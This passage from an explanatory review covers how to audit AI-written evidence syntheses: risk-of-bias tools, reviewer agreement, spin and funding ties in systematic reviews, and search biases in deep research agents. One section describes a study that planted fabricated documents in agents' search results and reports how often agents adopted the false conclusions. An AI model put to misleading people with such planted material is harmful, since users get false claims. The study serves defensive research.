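| Deviations from the intended treatment | Did patients and staff know who had which treatment? Yes. Did being in a trial lead people to depart from their assigned treatment? Probably no. Was the analysis appropriate? Yes. | Low |
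| Missing outcome data | Are there data for nearly all patients? Yes. | Low |
| Measurement of the outcome | Was the method unsuitable, or different between groups? No. Did the people rating the outcome know the treatment? Yes. Could this have influenced them? Yes. Is it likely that it did? Probably yes. | High |
| Selection of the reported result | Did the analysis follow a plan made before the data were available? Yes. Did the researchers pick the result from several measurements or analyses? No. | Low |

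The overall judgement is at least as severe as that for the worst domain, so this result is at high risk of bias. A result is at low risk only if all five domains are. If several domains raise some concerns, reviewers may judge the result to be at high risk.

The overall judgment depends on one answer. A second reviewer might think that patients' knowledge of their treatment probably didn't affect their ratings, perhaps because the questionnaire asks about concrete events such as waking at night. The algorithm would then propose "some concerns" for that domain and for the whole result, although the two reviewers agree on every fact about the trial. If a technician who didn't know the assignments had also measured the patients' lung function, the lung function result could be at low risk of bias in all five domains.

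*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) lets reviewers override its algorithm if they give a reason. It also tells them to raise concerns only about problems likely to have a notable effect on the result, which leaves further room for judgement.

### ROBINS-I and GRADE

ROBINS-I is the equivalent tool for studies that compare treatments without randomising patients. Suppose researchers compare people who bought mattress covers with people who didn't. The buyers may be richer or take their medication more reliably, and either difference could explain why they have fewer symptoms. This problem is called confounding. Reviewers use ROBINS-I to judge how far such a study falls short of the randomised trial it is meant to imitate. The tool has a domain for confounding and others for how the researchers selected patients and classified their treatments.

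GRADE rates certainty in the whole body of evidence on an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, patients or treatments that differ from those in the review question, or signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. If ten trials favoured mattress covers but all relied on ratings by patients who knew their treatment, reviewers would probably lower the rating by a level or two. Reviewers who disagree about individual trials may therefore also disagree about the certainty rating.

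### How well trained reviewers agree

In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently assess one result from each of 70 trials. Agreement on the overall judgement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). Agreement was 0.45 for randomisation, but only 0.04 for deviations from the intended treatment in trials where the question was the effect of assignment to treatment. Each assessment took 28 minutes on average.

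These raters had substantial expertise in systematic reviews but had not practised together first, according to the team's earlier abstract, *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*. Practice and shared instructions seem to help. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters assessed trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. Overall kappa on the first five trials was −0.15, which is worse than chance. The raters spent about 40 hours on this exercise and on writing instructions specific to the topic. Kappa then rose to 0.11 on the same five trials and reached 0.42 on the other 11. With so few trials, the later ones may have been easier to judge, which could explain some of the difference.

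Training has also improved agreement on other tools. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* compared inexperienced and experienced raters on 56 trials, using the older Cochrane tool. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 across domains after minimal training and from 0.41 to 0.90 after standardised training. For ROBINS-I, the GRADE Working Group (2021) reports that a training document tailored to the topic raised agreement on the overall judgement from "poor" to "fair".

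Published judgements are no more reliable. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, trained external reviewers reassessed 109 physical therapy trials with the older tool. Their overall judgements agreed with those in the Cochrane reviews about as often as chance would predict (kappa = 0.02).

As with screening, an auditor who penalised an AI for every mismatch with the published human judgements would therefore sometimes penalise correct answers. It is more reasonable to check whether the AI got the facts of the trial right and applied the tool's rules to them correctly.

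### Tests of AI models

In 2024, Lai and colleagues reported that two language models judged 30 trials with 84.5% and 89.5% accuracy. But the study used a modified version of the older tool, which depends on finding explicit statements in the text. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* contrasts these results with weaker ones on RoB 2.

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in spring 2025. The test used 100 trials from Cochrane reviews that had applied the older risk-of-bias tool, and 100 from meta-analyses in leading medical journals that had applied RoB 2. The published human judgements served as the correct answers.

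| Model | Kappa with humans, older tool | Kappa with humans, RoB 2 | Kappa with its own repeat, RoB 2 | High-risk results it rated high, RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 50% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 5% |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 20% |

The models were generally stricter than the humans and tended to find at least some concerns in most trials. They also failed to retrieve publicly available trial protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. This made their judgements on selective reporting worse, but replacing their answers in that domain with the human ones did not improve overall agreement.

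Nyrhi and colleagues note that human reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 on RoB 2, so the models were not far behind. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the human reviewers had not agreed on how to apply the tool. The raters in the cannabis review did much better once they had written instructions for their topic, whereas the models received a standard prompt. Similar instructions might improve a model's ratings too.

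*ROBOTO2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the signalling questions instead of the final judgements, using 245 paediatric trials that experts had assessed by hand. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.71 when it read the whole paper and 0.60 when it saw only the paragraph that seemed most relevant. The models often answered "no information" when the paper did contain evidence. For comparison, two human annotators answered 440 questions on 20 papers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement.

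Some of this caution may come from a lack of background knowledge. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, tell reviewers to answer "no information" if a paper says only that the trial was randomised. But reviewers can answer "probably yes" if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and published it in a journal with strict word limits, which requires knowing something about the unit and the journal.

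A more recent test does not rely on human labels. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, had ten models answer RoB 2's signalling questions for 626 results from 201 trials and give their own judgements for each domain and overall. They then applied the tool's rules to each model's answers and checked whether the results matched the model's own judgements. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was consistent at every step in 45% of assessments, and several open-weight models were consistent in almost none.

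Most of Gemini's failures came from the second domain, deviations from the intended treatment. Its judgements matched its answers 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time in the five domains, in the order of the table for the invented trial. Multiplying these rates gives 47%, close to the observed figure, and leaving out the second domain would raise it to 81%. Human raters' agreement in that domain was also barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.04), so the problem may lie partly in the tool itself.

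Human reviewers may override the algorithm, so a mismatch is not always a mistake, but it does need a reason. Developers can prevent accidental mismatches by having the model answer only the signalling questions and letting ordinary software apply the rules, as ROBOTO2 does, though the model can still answer the questions wrongly. Better models than any of these were available by late 2026, and they may well make fewer mistakes.

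### Web pages, news and company documents

Deep research agents also cite web pages, news stories and company documents, for which there seems to be no validated equivalent of RoB 2. Some of RoB 2's questions still apply. Suppose a company that sells mattress covers states that 93% of its customers slept better. A reader can ask how many customers answered the survey, whether they knew what they were testing, and whether the company chose this figure from several. The survey also had no comparison group. But no algorithm turns these answers into a judgement, and nobody has established how often two raters would agree.

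Reviewers using RoB 2 judge a result by how it was produced, not by who the researchers are. Sterne and colleagues left out the source of funding because they reasoned that it would affect a result only through the five domains. Web pages often give few details of method, so it is tempting to judge them by the publisher's reputation or by how scholarly they look.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* how badly an AI can misjudge sources. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. One such conclusion was that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted a new feature of a chemistry program, a feature that does not exist. The documents were written as papers, news articles, blogs or posts, and were attributed to institutions of varying standing. A document entered the final set of 5,933 only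 if five other tests, each using a different model with access to search, all identified it as misleading.

The researchers then added documents to the agents' search results, without putting them on the public web. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. They counted a report as misled only if it presented the false conclusion as its own. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the documents looked like papers from prestigious institutions.

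| Misleading documents in the search results | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One | 54.7% |
| Up to three | 61.0% |
| Up to three, from low-authority institutions | 46.2% |
| Up to three, written as posts | 37.5% |
| Up to three, added to the first search | 40.5% |
| Up to three, added just before the agent wrote its report | 85.5% |

Zhu and colleagues could not alter the search results of Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, so they supplied the documents as local files. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. An agent might reasonably trust files from its user more than pages it finds online, but the rate was only 8% when the files came from low-authority institutions.

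Models recognised these documents as misleading when asked to check them, but agents often accepted them in the middle of a longer task. Agents can therefore fail to use an ability that models have. These figures do not measure how often agents mislead people in ordinary use, because each document was written to answer the exact question and placed where the agent was likely to find it.

Explicitly instructing the agent to check sources helped somewhat. The instruction was to treat what it found as unverified, and to base important claims on a primary source or on independent sources that did not just repeat one another. In DeerFlow, this lowered the rate from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report gave rates of 20–58%. Using both worked best for two of the three models, but was slightly worse than using either alone for the third.

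### Judgements with quotations

Higgins and colleagues advise reviewers to support their answers with short quotations from the study where possible. For the invented trial, a reviewer could quote the sentences that report that patients without covers kept their usual bedding and that patients rated their own symptoms. A reader could check both in a minute and then decide whether "high risk" is too harsh. The quotations are especially useful because experts disagree so often, and a reader can see whether they disagree about the facts or about how much the facts matter. ROBOTO2 shows three passages from the paper beside each answer, and users can correct the answer or mark a passage as unhelpful.

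A model can quote relevant evidence and still reach the wrong judgement. Huang and colleagues tested models on 1,048 judgements made with the older tool, for which human reviewers had quoted their evidence. Even when a model picked out nearly the same passage as the reviewers, it reached the wrong judgement in 19% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. A reader who saw the passage might notice the error.

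In another 32% to 48% of all cases, the models gave the right judgement but their passage overlapped with the human one by less than 80%. Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses". That seems too severe, because the figure for Gemini 3 Flash falls from 46% to 3% if the required overlap is lowered to 10%, so most of the answers counted as guesses came with at least part of the right text.

Short quotations can also leave out necessary context. When Huang and colleagues gave one model only the sentences that experts had quoted, its accuracy was about three percentage points lower than when it had longer extracts. An AI should therefore link each quotation to its place in the document.

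An answer of "No information" is harder to support because there is no passage to quote. The AI can instead list the documents it read, so a reader can see whether it checked the trial's protocol or only the journal article. Quotations also give little protection against a fabricated source. The invented papers about the chemistry program contain clear sentences that support the false claim, and an agent could quote them accurately. A reader would need other evidence, such as the program's manual, to catch the error.

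## Can a fully reported review still mislead?

Van Boven and colleagues report a risk ratio of 3.39 for treating the whole bedroom against dust mites, but they present it only as a hypothesis because it comes from one small trial. They could instead have ended their abstract by claiming that treating the bedroom triples a patient's chance of improvement, the kind of wording methodologists call spin. The search, flow diagram, risk-of-bias ratings and pooled results would have stayed the same, and the review would have met PRISMA 2020 about as well.

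### Types of spin

Most research on the subject uses the classification in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016). They define spin as reporting, deliberate or not, that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the results show. They drew on earlier research and their own discussions to list 39 types in three categories. Thirteen of these, such as stressing one favourable trial when the meta-analysis was less favourable, occur only in systematic reviews.

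| Category | What the authors do | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | Leave out or play down something readers need | An abstract did not mention that only eight of the review's 36 trials contributed to the meta-analysis of the main outcome |
| Misleading interpretation | Claim more than the results support | A review of albumin, a protein given to seriously ill patients, called it "a safe treatment" on weak evidence |
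| Inappropriate extrapolation | Apply the findings to other patients, treatments or outcomes | A review of a whole class of psoriasis drugs ended by claiming that one particular drug works |

In the albumin review, the pooled risk ratio for death was 1.11, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.28, so the results were compatible with anything from 5% fewer deaths to 28% more. For patients with burns, the ratio was 1.76, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.78. Neither result was statistically significant. The reviewers treated this as evidence of safety, although the trials could not rule out a large increase in deaths.

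Yavchitz and colleagues also asked Cochrane editors and methodologists to rank the 21 types of spin that can occur in a title or abstract by how badly each would distort a reader's understanding. They invited 476 people and used 122 responses. The respondents ranked unsupported recommendations for medical practice first, misleading titles second and selective emphasis on favourable outcomes third. Hiding a conflict of interest came tenth, and they disagreed about it more than about any other type. The ranking records expert opinion, so it does not show how spin affects readers. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* (Balogun, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 300 cancer doctors that measured this effect. Doctors who read abstracts with spin were more likely to think, wrongly, that a treatment was beneficial.

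The definition excludes wording that makes a treatment look worse than it is. *Reverse spin bias* (2026) describes such wording in 20 reviews of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking and medical cannabis for pain. It lists techniques such as discrediting the trials, appealing to fear and omitting findings. A cannabis clinicians' group carries the article on its website, and 20 reviews on two disputed topics are weak evidence of how common the practice is. But excessive caution can also mislead, and some sponsors benefit from it.

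### How often reviews contain spin

Estimates of how many abstracts contain spin range from a few per cent to nearly all. *Spin in Systematic Reviews of Rehabilitation Journals Was High Prevalence* (2025) examined reviews published from 2020 to 2022. *Can we trust what we read on reviews abstracts* (Nascimento, Moseley and colleagues) examined reviews of treatments for low back pain. *Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies* (Galdino-Santos, Elagami and colleagues, 2026) covered fillings, crowns and other dental restorations. Balogun and colleagues examined reviews from three leading journals of arm and hand surgery, and *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* covered nerve damage from diabetes.

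| Study | Reviews | Types of spin counted | Abstracts with spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galdino-Santos and colleagues | 26 | 21 | 92.3% |
| Nascimento and colleagues | 65 | 7 | 80% |
| *Spin in Systematic Reviews of Rehabilitation Journals Was High Prevalence* | 200 | All three categories | 75.5% |
| Balogun and colleagues | 54 | 9 | 51.9% |
| *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* | 114 | 9 | No more than 4.4% for any one type |

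Part of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. Galdino-Santos and colleagues used all 21 types for abstracts, including a missing conflict-of-interest statement, which accounted for nine of their 26 abstracts. Many journals print that statement elsewhere in the article, so leaving it out of the abstract is at most a minor fault. Balogun and colleagues used the nine most severe types, but they sampled only reviews whose abstracts reported a significant difference, which probably raised their figure.

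Spin in the surgery journals was mostly a matter of missing caveats. Half of the abstracts claimed a benefit despite signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, and 41% claimed one despite a high risk of bias in the trials. Only two of the 54 overemphasised favourable outcomes. A reviewer can therefore report a careful risk-of-bias assessment in full and still ignore it in the conclusion.

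Reviewers also overstate safety. *Development and Evaluation of a Framework for Identifying and Addressing Spin* (Qureshi, Naaman and colleagues, 2024) checked 100 randomly chosen reviews for misleading statements about harm. Of the 58 reviews that had assessed harm, 28 contained at least one such statement, as did six of the 42 that had not.

Some evidence suggests that spin is rarer where reporting is more complete. In the rehabilitation journals, the odds of spin in the abstract were 61% lower among reviews that used PRISMA 2020 (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.76). But spin was so common that many of the PRISMA reviews must have contained it too. If 85% of the other reviews had spin, an odds ratio of 0.39 would mean that about 69% of the PRISMA reviews also had it. Teams that use PRISMA may also be more careful in general, which would explain some of the difference.

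Nascimento and colleagues scored each abstract on the 12 points of the PRISMA checklist for abstracts. The nine Cochrane abstracts fully reported 9.9 points on average, and the other 56 fully reported 4.1. Abstracts with higher scores tended to be longer and have less spin, and the researchers suggest that journals allow 500 words. A longer abstract has more room for a confidence interval and a warning about weak trials. But Galdino-Santos and colleagues found more spin in abstracts that exceeded their journal's word limit, so extra length alone probably won't help. They also found about twice as much spin in abstracts of reviews that did not report their funding (ratio 2.10, interval 1.22 to 3.59).

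PRISMA could hardly be expected to eliminate spin. Yavchitz and colleagues pointed out that the 2009 version gave limited guidance on interpretation. Authors can satisfy the 2020 version's one discussion item even if their interpretation does not follow from the results. Checking whether it does is a matter for appraisal, and ROBIS is the tool that addresses this most directly.

### Company ties and favourable conclusions

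Careless writing alone would not make spin consistently favour one party. In *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007) tested whether spin favours companies. They collected 124 meta-analyses of blood-pressure drugs published by the end of 2004, 49 of which had financial ties to a single drug company. They coded the results and the conclusions separately as favourable to the drug or not. The percentages below for the other 75 meta-analyses are calculated from published ratios.

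| | Favourable results | Favourable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to one drug company (49) | 55% | 92% |
| All others (75) | About 65% | About 73% |

The meta-analyses with company ties did not have more favourable results, but they were much more likely to have conclusions that favoured the drug. After adjustment for quality, the odds of a favourable conclusion were 5.11 times as high (interval 1.54 to 16.92). At least 18 of the 22 company-tied meta-analyses without favourable results still had favourable conclusions.

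One researcher, who knew about the financial ties, did most of the coding. A second, who did not know, coded a random sample of 24, and their agreement on the conclusions was moderate (kappa 0.60). A letter to the journal, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), objects that someone who expects company ties to produce favourable conclusions could easily read the conclusions as favourable. A favourable conclusion can also be legitimate without a significant result, for example when a new drug works as well as an old one and has fewer side effects. Neither objection seems strong enough to explain a gap between 55% and 92%, though the true gap may be smaller.

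Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche (2006), in *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses*, matched 24 Cochrane reviews with journal meta-analyses that compared the same two drugs for the same disease at about the same time. Drug companies had supported eight of the journal meta-analyses. Seven of these had a conclusion, and all seven recommended the company's newer drug without reservations. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did, even though the estimated effects were similar on average (P = 0.64).

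That average hides large differences within pairs, partly because the two teams had often included different trials. The Cochrane reviewers also tended to object to the newer drug's price, which is a reasonable concern but doesn't affect whether the drug works. Jørgensen and colleagues belonged to a Cochrane centre and knew which reviews were Cochrane's, but they published their notes on each of the eight pairs, so readers can check the comparisons. A follow-up with a broader sample, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, found a weaker pattern. Four of ten industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the drug without reservations, compared with 22% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.57). In all four, the sponsor sold the recommended drug but not the comparison drug.

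The best summary of this research is Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews*, by Hansen and colleagues (2019). Across seven studies with 411 systematic reviews, those with financial conflicts were 1.98 times as likely as those without to have favourable conclusions (interval 1.26 to 3.11). Hansen and colleagues found no clear difference in the results, but this finding adds little to the earlier work because it comes from the same 124 blood-pressure meta-analyses and a small set of matched pairs. They rated eight of the ten studies they included at high risk of bias, mainly because conflicted reviews may differ from others in ways the studies did not measure.

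### Food companies and doubt

A drug company wants a review to find a benefit, but a soft-drink company may be content with one that finds nothing definite. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013) examined 17 systematic reviews on whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, so there were 18 conclusions in total. Two researchers who did not know who had funded the reviews classified the conclusions.

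Five of the six conclusions from reviews with food-industry ties were that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with two of the other 12. The ratio of these proportions is 5.00, with a confidence interval from 1.29 to 19.34. In several of the industry-funded reviews, the reviewers acknowledged that some studies had found a link but stressed those studies' weaknesses. This criticism may be fair. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot show which side was right, but they argue from later trials that the link is real.

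Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020), in *Correction*, report an even larger difference for reviews of artificially sweetened drinks. Authors with food-industry conflicts reached favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews, compared with one of nine for other authors (ratio 7.36, interval 1.15 to 47.22). The original paper mistakenly printed "4/9" for the other authors, which a reader could have caught because 18/22 divided by 4/9 is only 1.84.

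Undeclared conflicts have been a problem for later studies. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews* found that half of the Cochrane reviews from 2019 had an author who declared a personal financial conflict, compared with 16% of reviews in other journals. Cochrane has strict disclosure rules, so its authors may simply declare more of their conflicts. If so, a study that sorts reviews by declared conflicts will count some conflicted reviews as unconflicted and understate the effect of financial conflicts. Yank and colleagues anticipated this by checking first authors' earlier papers, which were the only source for 12 of the 49 company ties. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* found favourable conclusions in 17 of 21 meta-analyses whose authors had industry funding, and in seven of nine that industry had funded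 directly. These groups are small, and agreement on what counted as favourable was again only moderate.

### Where a sponsor can act within the rules

A sponsor can influence a review without falsifying anything. Suppose a company that makes mattress covers pays for a review and the authors report every step. The company, or authors who want to please it, can still influence the review through choices at five points.

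| Step | A choice that favours the company | PRISMA items that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask whether covers reduce mite allergen in beds, not whether asthma improves | 3–4: reasons for the review and its question |
| Comparator | Compare covers with ordinary bedding, so that patients know who has a cover | 5 and 17: criteria; features of each study |
| Criteria | Include only trials since 2000, or only the company's own | 5–7 and 16: criteria, sources, searches, excluded studies |
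| Outcomes | Lead with the symptom scale that improved and mention medication use last | 10 and 24: outcomes sought; protocol and amendments |
| Wording | Call covers "effective" and leave the risk-of-bias ratings in a table | 2, 18, 20 and 22–23: abstract, risk of bias, pooled results, certainty, discussion |

Items 25 and 26 require a review to disclose its sponsor and its authors' competing interests, which tells a reader where to be suspicious. The other items require it to disclose its choices, but to judge those choices a reader still has to know the alternatives. For example, someone unfamiliar with asthma research might not realise that a cover can cut allergen levels without helping the patient.

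The pairs of reviews that Jørgensen and colleagues compared include examples of most of these choices. An industry-supported review of the antidepressant venlafaxine compared it with "some selected" drugs of one class and "certain" drugs of another, without a clear rule for selecting them. A review of inhaled steroids for asthma by company authors accepted only trials published after 1995. The Cochrane review included 16 trials that the company's review lacked, but ten of those were from after 1995, so the date limit can explain only six of the omissions. A review of the antidepressant paroxetine by company authors gave no search strategy, used the company's own database, and left out 12 trials that clearly met its criteria.

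The steroid reviews also differed over one outcome, blood levels of the hormone cortisol. The company's authors counted these levels as evidence that their drug was less harmful, while the Cochrane authors considered them an unreliable measure of harm. The two reviews of enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, differed mainly in their wording. Both pooled the same two trials, with 7,081 patients, and found a significant benefit. The Cochrane authors wrote that the older drug was cheaper and that longer trials were necessary. The industry-supported authors cited an economic study in which enoxaparin lowered the total cost of care.

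Full reporting under PRISMA would have exposed the missing search strategy and the vague selection of antidepressants. But it would have done little to resolve the disagreement between the enoxaparin reviews, because both teams could have reported everything and still made different recommendations.

### Redoing the analysis

Defenders of reporting standards can reply that disclosure doesn't have to prevent spin, because it lets outsiders redo the work, sometimes with important results. In 2001 a meta-analysis supported by the drug company Merck concluded that its painkiller rofecoxib did not increase the risk of blood clots in the arteries. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a later meta-analysis, without industry support, that found an increased risk. Evidence of that risk was already visible in publications the Merck-supported authors could have used. Rofecoxib left the market in 2004 because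 of clots.

The reply works best against selective inclusion, as in that case, and it depends on access to the trials. Twenty of the trials in the paroxetine review were "data on file" at the company. The Cochrane reviewers of inhaled steroids asked the trial authors for more data and got none. In a review of another asthma drug, one trial could not be traced because its reference was wrong. An outsider can learn from a complete report that such trials exist, but cannot include them without their results.

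Redoing the analysis may accomplish very little when the problem is the wording. Hamilton and colleagues repeated ten published meta-analyses and found that the pooled result seldom changed meaningfully. The blood-pressure meta-analyses suggest that authors with company ties often report the numbers fairly but overstate what they show. A reader can detect this without rerunning the analysis by comparing the conclusion with the confidence interval.

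Few readers seem to make that comparison. Balogun and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of internal medicine doctors said they mostly read only the abstract. Even readers who look at the results can struggle to interpret them. Yavchitz and colleagues describe a study in which hospital doctors and final-year medical students had to choose a suitable conclusion for each of four Cochrane abstracts. Most could not correctly identify the direction and strength of the evidence.

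### Spin in AI summaries

Many people now get a review's conclusion from an AI summary, which can add spin or repeat spin already in the review. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether summaries add it. The study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to find claims broader than the source. For example, a model might turn "patients with covers reported fewer symptoms in this trial" into "mattress covers reduce asthma symptoms", or into advice to buy a cover. The first change drops the limits of the study, and the second adds an unsupported recommendation, the type of spin that Cochrane's experts ranked most severe.

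Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation that summaries written by people had (odds ratio 4.85, interval 3.06 to 7.70). Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but all of them are much less capable than the models of late 2026, and the trend may not have continued. A general statement is not always wrong. If 30 good trials agree that a treatment works, "the treatment works" is a fair summary, but a single trial rarely justifies that statement.

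*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether spin in sources misleads models. The researchers gave 22 models abstracts of medical trials with and without spin and asked how beneficial the treatment seemed. Spin raised the models' ratings more than it had raised those of human experts. It also carried over into plain-language summaries that the models wrote. The models could usually recognise spin when asked to look for it, much as models could with Zhu and colleagues' invented documents. Suitable prompts reduced the effect of spin.

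Spin that an agent repeats from a review is hard for a rater to catch. If an agent writes that albumin is safe and cites the review that called it "a safe treatment", a rater who checks the citation will find that the source supports the sentence. The rater would need to look at the pooled risk of death to see the problem. Developers could make the problem easier to see by having agents take their claims from a review's results instead of its conclusions, and print the main estimate, its interval and the certainty rating beside each claim. An answer that reads "albumin is safe (risk ratio for death 1.11, interval 0.95 to 1.28)" would at least let an informed reader object. In a separate step from writing the summary, the agent could also compare the review's conclusion with its results and report any mismatch.

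### Passing on who paid

The reviews that an AI system reads often leave out funding information. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* found that 13 of 29 meta-analyses from 2017 and 2018 gave no funding source. An AI system that reads only those 13 cannot tell its user who funded them.

There is much less evidence on how often AI syntheses pass on existing disclosures. An agent that works from snippets or abstracts will probably miss many of them, since journals commonly print funding statements at the end of the article. It could therefore report that an industry-funded review of sugary drinks found the evidence inconclusive, and never mention the sponsor, without misstating anything it read.

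PRISMA offers a partial model for reporting funding. Items 25 and 26 cover the review's own funding and competing interests, and under item 10, reviewers list the other details they sought from each study, such as funding. An agent could record the funder of each source it relies on. It would need separate entries for sources that declare no industry funding, sources with no funding statement, and sources whose full text it never opened. Otherwise, a blank entry for a company's trial of mattress covers would look the same as one for an independent trial.

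## Can an auditor tell whether the sources read were representative?

An agent can name the funder of each source, quote every source accurately, and still mislead its user because it read mostly one side of the evidence. To detect this, an auditor needs to know what else the agent could have read. Schmidt and Gøtzsche knew this for the narrative reviews of dust mites. Researchers have recently started comparing what AI agents read with what they could have read.

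### Accurate citations and the wider literature

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking only whether a cited page supports its sentence is too narrow, because the page may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. One of its examples is a claim from SciFact, a dataset for testing fact-checkers, that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. SciFact labels the claim true, and the attached study did find no increase, but newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A rater who opened only the attached study would approve the claim.

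In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues also had doctoral students check claims in deep research reports on their own specialities against the wider literature. Excluding claims the researchers had deliberately falsified, 27% of the claims in the test set lacked support. The true share across whole reports is probably lower, because the researchers oversampled important claims and those an automatic checker had flagged. The figure also combines invented sources and misread numbers with omitted counter-evidence. *DeepFact* gives no separate rate for claims that match their citations but conflict with other research, so it doesn't show how common that problem is.

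Checking each claim against the whole literature would not fully show whether the sources were representative, since every claim in a one-sided report can be true. An auditor has to look for bias in the selection of sources.

### How early results steer a search

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents answering real users cited only 1.7% to 34% of the results their searches returned, depending on the platform. Some selection is unavoidable, but what an agent finds early can influence its later queries, which pages it opens and when it stops searching.

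In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failed searches to the first stage at which the error became unrecoverable. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, began with poor early exploration. The figure was about 6% on another set, GAIA, so the problem depends heavily on the task. To address it, they had the agent list several hypotheses, run a short separate search for each, and compare the evidence before committing to one. This raised one model's score on a smaller version of BrowseComp from 46.7 to 60.0. Five ordinary searches followed by a vote reached 56.7, so most of the gain seems to come from searching more than once.

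Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed the searches of six agents, including Google's and OpenAI's. The agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of a search than from the earlier ones, even though the later passages tended to be more relevant. They also favoured information that appeared in many passages. Among highly relevant groups of similar passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. An agent could therefore use three news stories about one favourable trial of mattress covers and ignore the single report of an unfavourable trial. Zhan and colleagues chose tasks because two other agents had done badly on them, so these biases may be weaker in ordinary use.

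Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran a more controlled test in which ten models searched small collections of invented documents. The first page of results always contained one document supporting a wrong answer and one supporting the right one. Putting the document with the wrong answer first made nine of the models 7.6 to 66 percentage points more likely to adopt that answer. When the models received all the evidence at once, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The search test was rather harsh, since the agents had only three tool calls. In the paper's printed example, three documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one, so an agent that had opened one of each had little except order to guide it.

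In another of their tests, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points for two versions of GPT-5.6, mainly because their searches found less evidence against the suggestion. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss. Reading more opposing evidence did not always improve accuracy. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, one model, MiniMax M2.5, opened such evidence more often but gave fewer correct answers.

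What users say about themselves can also affect which sources an agent cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) audited agents' citations of news articles and found that they shifted to the right when the user claimed to be a Republican or to distrust the media. The audit supplied the same pool of articles each time, so differences in the available material cannot explain the shift.

### Causal Evidence Selection Correction

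In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), a statistical method for this kind of audit. It starts with a candidate pool of *N* documents, fixed before the evaluation, that the agent could have read. Each document has a score *Y*ᵢ between −1 and +1 for the direction of its evidence. A trial that clearly favoured mattress covers would score close to +1, and one that clearly counted against them close to −1. The target is the average score over the whole pool, θ* = Σ*Y*ᵢ / *N*. The Opened Mean is the average over only the documents that the agent read.

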